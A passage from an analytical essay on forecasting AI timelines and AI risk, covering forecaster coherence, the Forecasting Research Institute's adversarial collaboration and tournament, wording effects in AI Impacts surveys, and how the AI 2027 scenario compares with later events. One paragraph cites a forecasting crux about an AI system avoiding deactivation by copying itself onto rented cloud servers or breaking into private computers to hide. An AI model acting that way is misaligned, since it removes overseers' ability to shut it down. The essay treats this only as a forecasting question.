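If the chance per period stays constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance in the next five years should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their probabilities more slowly than this. The check takes almost no effort and would be useful for AI timelines, where people often give probabilities for several dates. A forecaster may deliberately depart from the formula because the chance per period can change, but she should be able to say why she expects the risk to rise or fall.

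Passing the check doesn't make a forecast accurate. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 1% chance each year and one who thinks it has a 10% chance can both follow the formula perfectly. Someone whose five-year probability is too high may be more accurate at longer horizons if she breaks the formula by raising her later probabilities too slowly, so that the two errors cancel out. Tetlock and colleagues say that the more accurate forecasters were also more coherent, but in their analysis expertise did not significantly predict how closely people followed the formula.

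A third substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which a researcher rewards participants for how closely they predict the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The researcher can score them within days, even on a question about 2100. If participants expect the other group to reason well, their best strategy is to work out the right answer themselves, since the others should arrive at it too.

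Reciprocal scoring fails when the other group shares a mistake. Suppose the evidence supports 30% but most forecasters say 60%. Someone who argues the opposite, finds a decisive objection and moves to 30% will lose points unless the others find it too. The choice of group also matters. Scoring the nuclear experts of 1997 on how well they matched the non-experts would have penalised them for judgments that turned out to be better. The method can encourage careful thought, but it measures agreement, so it can't show that considering alternatives improved anyone's calibration.

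Tetlock and colleagues also suggest having forecasters practice on simulations of complex systems, such as battlefields or financial markets. Unlike history, a simulation can be run thousands of times to find out how often each outcome occurs. A researcher could ask some forecasters to write rival scenarios before each run and check whether their probabilities came closer to those frequencies than the others' did. This would test the technique quickly, on a task more like real forecasting than a quiz question is. But a forecaster who learned to lower her probabilities by ten percentage points in a simulated market would still have to find out whether that adjustment was right for the real market.

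## How AI forecasters respond to opposing arguments and question wording

People who forecast AI can test their reasoning against someone who disagrees with them, even though they can't replay history to see how often they would have been right. If people are overconfident because they neglect the other side, a well-informed opponent should help more than a list of objections they write themselves. The best evidence on this comes from forecasts of how dangerous AI will be. Evidence on forecasts of when it will arrive comes mostly from surveys, where rewording a question can change the answers more than years of AI progress do.

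### Eight weeks with the other side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project from April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, and two experts.

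The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not when advanced AI will arrive. A catastrophe counted if it killed everyone or if, for at least a million years, it kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for short-term questions that might settle their dispute.

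| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the project | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Each group's median forecast moved towards the other's by a fifth of its starting value, but for the sceptics that was only 0.02 percentage points. The concerned group's fall of 5 points looks more substantial, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The researchers had no comparison group that kept forecasting without meeting an opponent, so the concerned group's median might have fallen anyway.

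The sceptical and concerned groups could each summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. They disagreed less about the next few years than about how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They agreed much more about the next thousand years. Over that period, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

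These expectations came from different starting points. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups used history but chose different comparisons, and more argument about AI wouldn't necessarily show which comparison was better.

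One of these disagreements is over how long AI will take to surpass people. The change in risk forecasts doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind about this, because someone could move their expected date from 2060 to 2045 and still give almost the same chance of catastrophe by 2100.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants called a short-term question a crux if its answer, usually known by 2030, should change their forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned forecaster who starts at 25%. She gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her forecast to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. These figures have to average out to her present forecast:

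$$0.2\times6.2\%+0.8\times29.7\%=25\%$$

If they averaged 15%, she would already expect the evidence to lower her forecast by 10 points, so she should lower it now.

The best crux for narrowing the gap concerned tests by ARC Evals (now METR), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Learning the result was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Even this small reduction assumes that people will react as they predicted, and they may instead find reasons to discount the result.

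People may also disagree about what the result was. One condition was that an AI system could avoid deactivation while operating outside a controlled environment. It might do this by renting space from several cloud companies and copying itself onto each, or it might have to break into secure private computers and hide there. The second is much harder, so two people could give different probabilities without disagreeing about AI.

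### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The project followed a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, diseases and other causes. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that the participants changed their views very little in response to one another.

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages over four months. The organisers designed the incentives to reward accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so that participants would be less likely to keep good arguments to themselves. However, nobody could pay participants for being right about 2100 while the tournament was running, so on the longest-range questions an explanation could persuade people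 without anyone knowing whether it had made their forecasts more accurate.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, at the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high probabilities for AI risk tended to do the same for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. This suggests that part of the disagreement came from differing views of how fragile the world is in general, which arguments about AI alone would be unlikely to change.

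The tournament's organisation may also have made persuasion harder. Participants had been forecasting for months before experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments, and by then they no longer had to post in the forum. Some may have been tired. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He was more worried about AI than most superforecasters, so he may not have been typical, but his account suggests that participants may not have heard the best case against their views.

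Participants in the 2023 project engaged with the other side for longer and demonstrably understood it, yet the sceptics' median hardly moved. Fatigue and misunderstanding are therefore less convincing explanations for the tournament's result. But both projects recruited people who had already thought about these questions or had a record of forecasting well, and someone who has never considered AI might respond very differently.

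Rival scientists who work together also seldom give up their original views, even when they can run experiments to test them. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists' answers described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% were more complicated. Some scientists had learned when their own theory held and when their rival's did, an improvement that a single probability wouldn't capture. But the scientists were describing their own open-mindedness, so they may have overstated how much they changed.

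### Hearing an opponent and arguing against oneself

A person arguing against herself can raise only the objections she thinks of, and some of Koriat and colleagues' volunteers struggled to think of any. An opponent solves this problem because she has her own facts and a reason to present them well. She can also point out when a reply doesn't address her objection.

Hearing an argument from an opponent can make a forecaster want to defeat it. A sceptic who hears that AI systems may develop dangerous goals can look for a flaw in the argument, find one, and become surer of her view. If she had written the objection herself, she would have had no rival to answer and perhaps less pride at stake. An opponent's best argument may also depend on an assumption she rejects, whereas the objections she writes herself at least have to seem plausible to her.

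An informed opponent's disagreement is evidence. If a forecaster puts the probability at 1% and someone who knows as much as she does puts it at 25%, one of them has probably made a mistake, and she has no obvious reason to assume it's the other person. This could justify moving towards her opponent's estimate even if none of the arguments persuaded her. Participants in the 2023 project cared what other people thought, and for both groups a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Waiting for peers is reasonable if they are likely to notice new evidence first, but it works badly if they are all waiting for one another.

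If two opponents move closer together, they haven't necessarily found good arguments. For example, if one forecasts 25% and the other 1%, both could move to 13% just by splitting the difference.

| | Average Brier score before | Average Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Catastrophe | 0.771 | 0.757 |

Their average score improves by about 0.014 whether or not there is a catastrophe, because each of them moved 12 points and the square of 0.12 is 0.0144. They would get the same improvement by splitting the difference without discussing AI at all. One of them also becomes less accurate. If there is no catastrophe, the score of the person who started at 1% worsens from 0.0001 to 0.017.

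Nobody can yet tell whether lowering its forecast to 20% made the concerned group better calibrated. The fact that the sceptics didn't change their forecast doesn't prove they were stubborn, because they were correct to keep it if it was about right.

### Every task or every occupation

The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as any opposing argument. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks some participants when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when all occupations will be fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

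The researchers' answers don't fit this logic. In October 2023, AI Impacts ran its third survey, asking 2,778 participants nearly the same questions as before (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them a 50% chance of being able to automate all occupations until 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

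AI Impacts' fourth survey, published in September 2026, again found a gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the forecast date for a 50% chance that AI could do every task was 2042, compared with 2098 for every occupation. Between 2016 and 2024, the date for every task moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. The 56-year difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations is about three times as large as that shift.

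Researchers gave these latest answers in December 2024, 21 months before publication, so they might not say 2042 today. AI Impacts invited people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less there.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers one explanation for the gap, which is that full automation requires both capable machines and businesses that adopt them. Adoption would be a good reason for a delay of some years. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, although some researchers may have answered when employers would automate them.

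The two wordings may also lead researchers to imagine different futures. "Every task" could suggest a long list of separate jobs for a computer, such as translating a page or writing a program. "Every occupation" could suggest a nurse, a plumber or a judge, and a researcher who can't picture a machine replacing one of them will give a late date. Listing several ways a country could break up makes a break-up seem more likely, because any one of them is enough. Thinking of particular occupations instead makes the forecast later, because a single job that machines can't do is enough to delay the date.

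AI Impacts' researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, so it is hard to attribute a gap of decades to anything except the questions. If the two events are nearly the same, the two sets of forecasts can't both be well calibrated. The gap doesn't show which set is wrong, so the survey provides no basis for quoting only 2042 or only 2098.

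Rewording a question doesn't always have such a large effect. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked about the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% across all three versions, though individual versions could still have differed in ways that cancelled out. All three versions also covered a broader range of outcomes than the 2023 debates did. The debates wouldn't have counted it as a catastrophe if billions of people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to AI.

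### From answers to a single date

A date such as 2042 also depends on how the researchers combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. An analyst uses judgment both in fitting a smooth probability distribution to each person's three points and in combining those distributions into one.

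Suppose three researchers give a 50% chance of arrival by 2035, 2045 and 2150, respectively. The median date is 2045. If they put the chance of arrival by 2045 at 65%, 50% and 5%, the average probability for that year is only 40%. An analyst who averages the probabilities will therefore report a later date than one who takes the median, even though both use the same answers. One researcher expects rapid change and another expects little for a century, so neither reported date necessarily describes how any of the three thinks the future will unfold.

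Adding a condition to a question can also shift the forecast date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050.

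Suppose one expert gave it an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. She would then give it a 40% chance by 2050, and would reach 50% only at a later date. This calculation is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. But someone who reads only "2050" might think the experts gave it a 50% chance by then, which shows how easily a reader can drop the condition and make a forecast sound more confident.

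### Supposing a scenario and believing it

Forecasters often give a different probability when asked to suppose that a scenario has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI progress will soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. AI experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

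The rise, presumably among the superforecasters, doesn't mean they had changed their minds. Suppose a superforecaster gives the scenario a 30% chance. She can believe that a speed-up has an 18% chance if it happens and about a 3.7% chance if it doesn't, which gives the same 8% overall:

$$0.3\times18\%+0.7\times3.7\%\approx8\%$$

The forecaster would have changed her mind only if thinking about the scenario led her to raise her overall forecast above 8%. For example, if she raised the scenario's probability from 30% to 50%, her overall forecast would rise to about 11%. To detect such a change, a researcher has to ask for the overall forecast after the exercise, without telling anyone to assume that the scenario is true.

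### A trial with rival AI scenarios

Neither the debates nor the surveys tested whether reading or writing a rival scenario changes the date a forecaster gives. In a 2024 post on the AI Impacts blog, Katja Grace and Nathan Young described an informal survey in which they presented 500 people with an argument that AI is risky. Such an argument need not mention timing, and a person could become more worried about AI without expecting it any sooner.

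A direct test would randomly assign AI researchers to one of five groups. The first group would read a detailed scenario in which machines can do every task by the early 2030s. The second would read an equally detailed scenario in which progress stalls and machines can't do every task before 2070. The third would read both scenarios, with half the group reading them in each order. The fourth would write the strongest reasons why their own expected date might be wrong. The fifth would read an equally long text about AI that contains no forecast.

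Everyone would then use the same definition to give the probability that AI reaches that level by 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100. These probabilities would not have to reach 100%, because AI may never reach that level. If people gave earlier dates after reading the fast scenario and later dates after the slow one, the explanation effect would extend to AI timelines. If people who read both gave the same middle date as the fifth group but spread their probability over more years, the exercise would have lowered their confidence without changing their best guess. Repeating the trial with "every occupation" in place of "every task" would show whether considering rival scenarios reduces the effect of wording.

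Suppose forecasts for 2040 typically vary between people by about 30 percentage points (their standard deviation), and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Using the same standard of evidence as for a forecaster's record, she needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\times30^2}{5^2}\approx565$$

people in each group, or about 2,820 for all five. AI Impacts' 2023 survey was almost large enough. The 1,580 people in its latest analysis would be enough for only two groups, so a cheaper version might compare reading both scenarios with reading the neutral text.

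The answers would be available within weeks, but they would show only how the forecasts changed. To see whether calibration improved, the researcher would also have to ask everyone to forecast many AI events due within a year or so, such as whether a system will reach a given score on a test, and then compare the forecasts with the outcomes. The persuasion tournament's organisers included short-term questions for a similar reason, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has now scored the first of them. Random assignment would add the comparison the tournament lacked, between people who had considered rival scenarios and similar people who hadn't.

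## How written scenarios affect AI timeline forecasts

AI forecasters read and argue about scenarios far longer than those psychologists have given to study volunteers. A scenario can show a forecaster a bottleneck or shortcut she had overlooked, which is a good reason to change her timeline. It can also make one path so easy to picture that she gives it too much weight. Two works from April 2025 give conflicting accounts of the coming years, and one is specific enough to check against events.

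### A dated story and a general argument

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. Each system does more of the work of producing the next one. During 2027, AI goes from taking over coding to far surpassing people. The story has two endings, one where the race continues and one where it slows down.

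The five writers say they aim for accuracy, although they call their story one of many possible futures and planned to give prizes for the best rival scenarios. They argue that describing a complete scenario reveals questions a forecaster would otherwise miss, and can make a possibility seem either more or less likely. Specific claims also let people check later who was right. They cite as a precedent a scenario that one of them wrote in 2021, which got many things wrong but predicted export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT. That is impressive, but the example may reflect selection, since people who wrote bad scenarios in 2021 have had little reason to mention them.

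Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. They are describing today's AI, predicting the foreseeable future and advising how to treat AI. In accompanying slides, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and the spread of those products. He warns that testing a model doesn't tell us whether the products are useful. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor add that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects.

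A reader could accept much of both works. For example, an AI company might automate most of its own research by 2030 while hospitals, courts and builders take decades to change how they work. Whether transformative AI had arrived by 2030 would then depend on whether it was defined by AI's capabilities or by its effects on society.

*AI 2027* is easier to imagine, however, because it has companies, dates and revenue figures, while *AI as Normal Technology* is mostly a general argument. Carroll found that imagining an election outcome made it seem more likely. If the same is true here, readers may remember the *AI 2027* story better and give it more weight than its evidence deserves. A reader who wants a fair comparison may have to write a detailed story of slow adoption herself.

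Forecasters can describe a fast path to powerful AI in detail and still consider it unlikely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes what progress would have to look like for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to come true, then gives the prediction about a 6% chance. Treating a scenario as a set of requirements to check may keep a forecaster from overestimating its probability. But without a forecast from before the exercise, there is no way to tell how the exercise affected the estimate.

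### The year in the title

People often take the year in a scenario's title as its authors' forecast. The year used in the story, the year its authors think most likely and their median date can be very different.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in that year | 8% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 45% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of that year | 8% | 24% | 37% | 47% | 55% | |

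The most likely arrival year is 2027, but there is a 76% chance that the AI won't have arrived by the end of that year. The median is 2030, the first year by which arrival is more likely than not. Any particular story in which the AI arrives in 2027 is much less likely than arrival in 2027. If the story adds ten details, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, its probability falls below 2%.

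Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. The story's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published. The whole team still thought 2027 was among the most likely years, or close to it.

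Others involved expected a longer wait. According to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, Lifland's median forecast for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. The term means roughly an AI that could take over a leading company's programming. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the accompanying timeline forecast, expected such an AI to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

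In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Two months later, the Irish Examiner still ran a news report on their longer timelines under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article explains that 2027 was a "most likely" guess, but someone who read only the headline could think that a scheduled event had been postponed.

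### Giving each scenario a weight

A forecaster can use several scenarios without treating any of them as her forecast. Suppose she wants the probability that AI reaches some defined level by 2030. She gives each scenario a weight, estimates the probability of reaching that level by 2030 in each one, multiplies each probability by its scenario's weight, and adds the results.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of arrival by 2030 | Weight × chance |
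|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| Steady progress | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Stalled progress | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.314 |

Her forecast is 31%. She then reads another vivid story of fast progress and adds it to the list with a weight of 0.15 and the same 70% chance of arrival. The weights now sum to 1.15, so she divides by 1.15:

$$\frac{0.314+0.15\times0.70}{1.15}\approx0.364$$

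Rescaling makes her weights sum to one again but doesn't correct the imbalance. Fast progress now has 39% of the total weight instead of 30%, which raises her forecast to 36%. The result depends on which kind of story she happened to read last. If she had instead added a second story of stalled progress with the same weight, her forecast would have been 28%.

If she divided the original 0.30 between the two fast stories, her forecast would stay at 31%. That is right unless the new story describes a route she hadn't allowed for, such as AI speeding up AI research.

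Writing a scenario can also change the forecaster's estimate of how likely AI is to arrive if that scenario happens. While writing the fast story, she may realise that it needs power stations that take years to build, and lower her estimate of the chance of arrival by 2030 in that scenario from 70% to 50%. Her overall forecast then falls to 25%, so writing a detailed story about rapid progress has correctly made her expect AI later.

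### Checking AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* made enough claims about 2025 for its authors to score some of them before 2027 began. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
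|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The figure of 65% depends on how the group combined the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which are higher because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The group preferred the lower figures because it thinks computing power is a weaker sign of how close AI is to a given ability. This choice is reasonable, but the group was grading its own scenario and could see what each method would give.

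The group converted the pace into dates by stretching the story's timeline. In the story, coding is fully automated in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take about 32 months (21/0.65), which gives late 2027. Superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

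*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) repeated the exercise in August. The AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%, which implies automated coding by mid-2027. The rise from 65% only partly reflects faster progress, because the group had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The story's account of China was less accurate, since the group saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects.

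Stretching the story's calendar shows when its remaining events would happen if its causal claims are right. A pace of 75% is little evidence that better coding will lead to automated research, or that automated research will lead to superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* would also lead a reader to expect rising revenue and test scores from a useful new technology, so these are weak evidence for either work over the other. The grading can't measure calibration because the story didn't attach a probability to each claim.

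### Scores from other AI forecasts

Forecasters in the persuasion tournament gave probabilities that can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute has outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects from AI to renewable energy. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

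Longterm Wiki, which summarises the institute's work, reports broader averages. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. A low figure isn't always a mistake, because if a question divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges, a calibrated forecaster gives only 10% to the range that turns out to be right. The gap between the groups is more informative. It suggests that experts had a better sense of how fast AI was improving, although one general advance in AI can raise scores on several tests at once, so the results aren't independent.

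The institute's newer panel has made similar errors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. He also compared several forecasts with events.

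| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
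| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Other forecasts for 2025 were instead too optimistic about benchmarks. In another survey, which the AI Futures Project mentions, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best system got 81%. A forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who had recorded her predictions in December 2024, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Lowering all her benchmark forecasts for 2026 in response would probably have made them worse.

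Benchmark forecasts are only loosely related to timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have a long timeline because she thinks the tests are a poor guide to what AI can do at work. High scores would then confirm her short-term forecasts but give her little reason to change her timeline.

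Most forecasters have also been right about something closer to transformative AI. Todd notes that they expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there haven't been any. This fits *AI as Normal Technology*, but it hardly contradicts *AI 2027*, in which the greatest changes are still to come in 2026. A forecaster who underestimated mathematics scores may have been right about how slowly businesses change, and she needs to know which of these judgments matters more for the event she is forecasting.

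### Timelines in late 2026

The largest recent change followed a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, measured by test scores, the company was progressing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with AI's help. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't judge how well it supports the conclusion.

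Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier. Their estimates differ greatly from those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered before METR's report.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
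| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | As fast as is technically feasible | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, June 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster, June 2026 | Same as for the experts | It happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |

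Definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050. A company could automate its research before AI outperforms lawyers and accountants, and a panel may take time to agree that this has happened. But automating all white-collar work is close to outperforming people in every mainly non-physical occupation, so much of the gap must come from other beliefs. Experts can also disagree about the date even when their median is 2050. Murphy and colleagues found that, across their panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

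Timelines have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The August forecasts were slightly earlier again. In the AI Impacts surveys, almost all of the 19-year shift in the date for machines doing every task came after 2022. Portfolio reports that researchers still gave 2059 that year.

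The November change shows how much can depend on one hard-to-measure quantity. METR thought progress at Anthropic might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In their earlier grading, AI's contribution to research had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario. At the bottom of METR's range, with the same 80% share, the factor would be only about 1.24.

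Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. The group was right to revise a model that had apparently failed, but it couldn't establish why the model was wrong. It also produced one of its new estimates from the same model, by keeping only the runs that match METR's figures. Several simpler methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but many rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

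Other forecasters think the group's timelines are too short. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and worries that people are treating a possibility as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam's evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and concerns everyday work, while METR studied test scores at Anthropic, so both could be right. If they are, a forecaster has to decide whether faster progress on tests will soon lead to faster progress in real research.

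### A procedure for using scenarios

A forecaster could take five steps to use scenarios in an AI timeline. Experiments support some of these steps, but no experiment has tested the whole procedure or any single step on forecasts of transformative AI.

1. She defines the event and gives it a probability for several dates, starting from a base rate or a trend. The tournament course that taught base rates made people's forecasts of world events more accurate, although it taught other techniques as well. A trend isn't a neutral starting point, because she has to choose when it begins. Todd says many of his early forecasts were too slow because he placed them between the faster trend since 2024 and the older, slower one.

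2. She writes one plausible scenario in which AI arrives earlier than she expects and one in which it arrives later, with about the same amount of detail. Experiments show that explaining a plausible second outcome can undo the effect of explaining the first, but not that the resulting forecasts are better calibrated.

3. She gives weights to the two scenarios and to everything else, so that the weights sum to one. This prevents totals like the 158% that Tetlock's experts produced, but experiments haven't shown that it makes long-range forecasts more accurate. The remainder needs its own weight. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* complains that one of the institute's surveys asked people to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no way to answer "none of these".

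4. She names early signs that should separate the scenarios and estimates how likely each sign is in each scenario. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters did something similar when they predicted how AI progress would change if tests gave various hypothetical results. Nobody has yet shown that doing this improves timelines.

5. She records her forecast before and after the exercise, with the definition, the conditions and her reasons for any change. Memory isn't enough, as Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found with their lawyers. Keeping a record doesn't improve a forecast by itself, but without one she can't find out whether the scenarios helped.

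The fourth step is the hardest to do well, because the most visible signs may be the least informative. Suppose she considers two signs that she could check at the end of 2027. One is that AI companies' revenue has doubled in a year. The other is that independent researchers with full access find that AI is making a company's research three times as fast. She estimates the probability of each sign in each of her three scenarios, then uses Bayes's rule to calculate how seeing that sign would change the scenarios' weights and therefore the chance of arrival by 2030.

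| Sign | Probability if progress is fast, steady, stalled | Her forecast if she sees it | Her forecast if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue doubles | 95%, 80%, 40% | 37% | 14% |
| Research is three times as fast | 60%, 20%, 5% | 50% | 24% |

Doubled revenue would raise her forecast only from 31% to 37%, because she expects it in the steady scenario too. She would learn much more if revenue didn't double. The research finding would raise her forecast to 50%, so she should look for it even though it's harder to measure than revenue.
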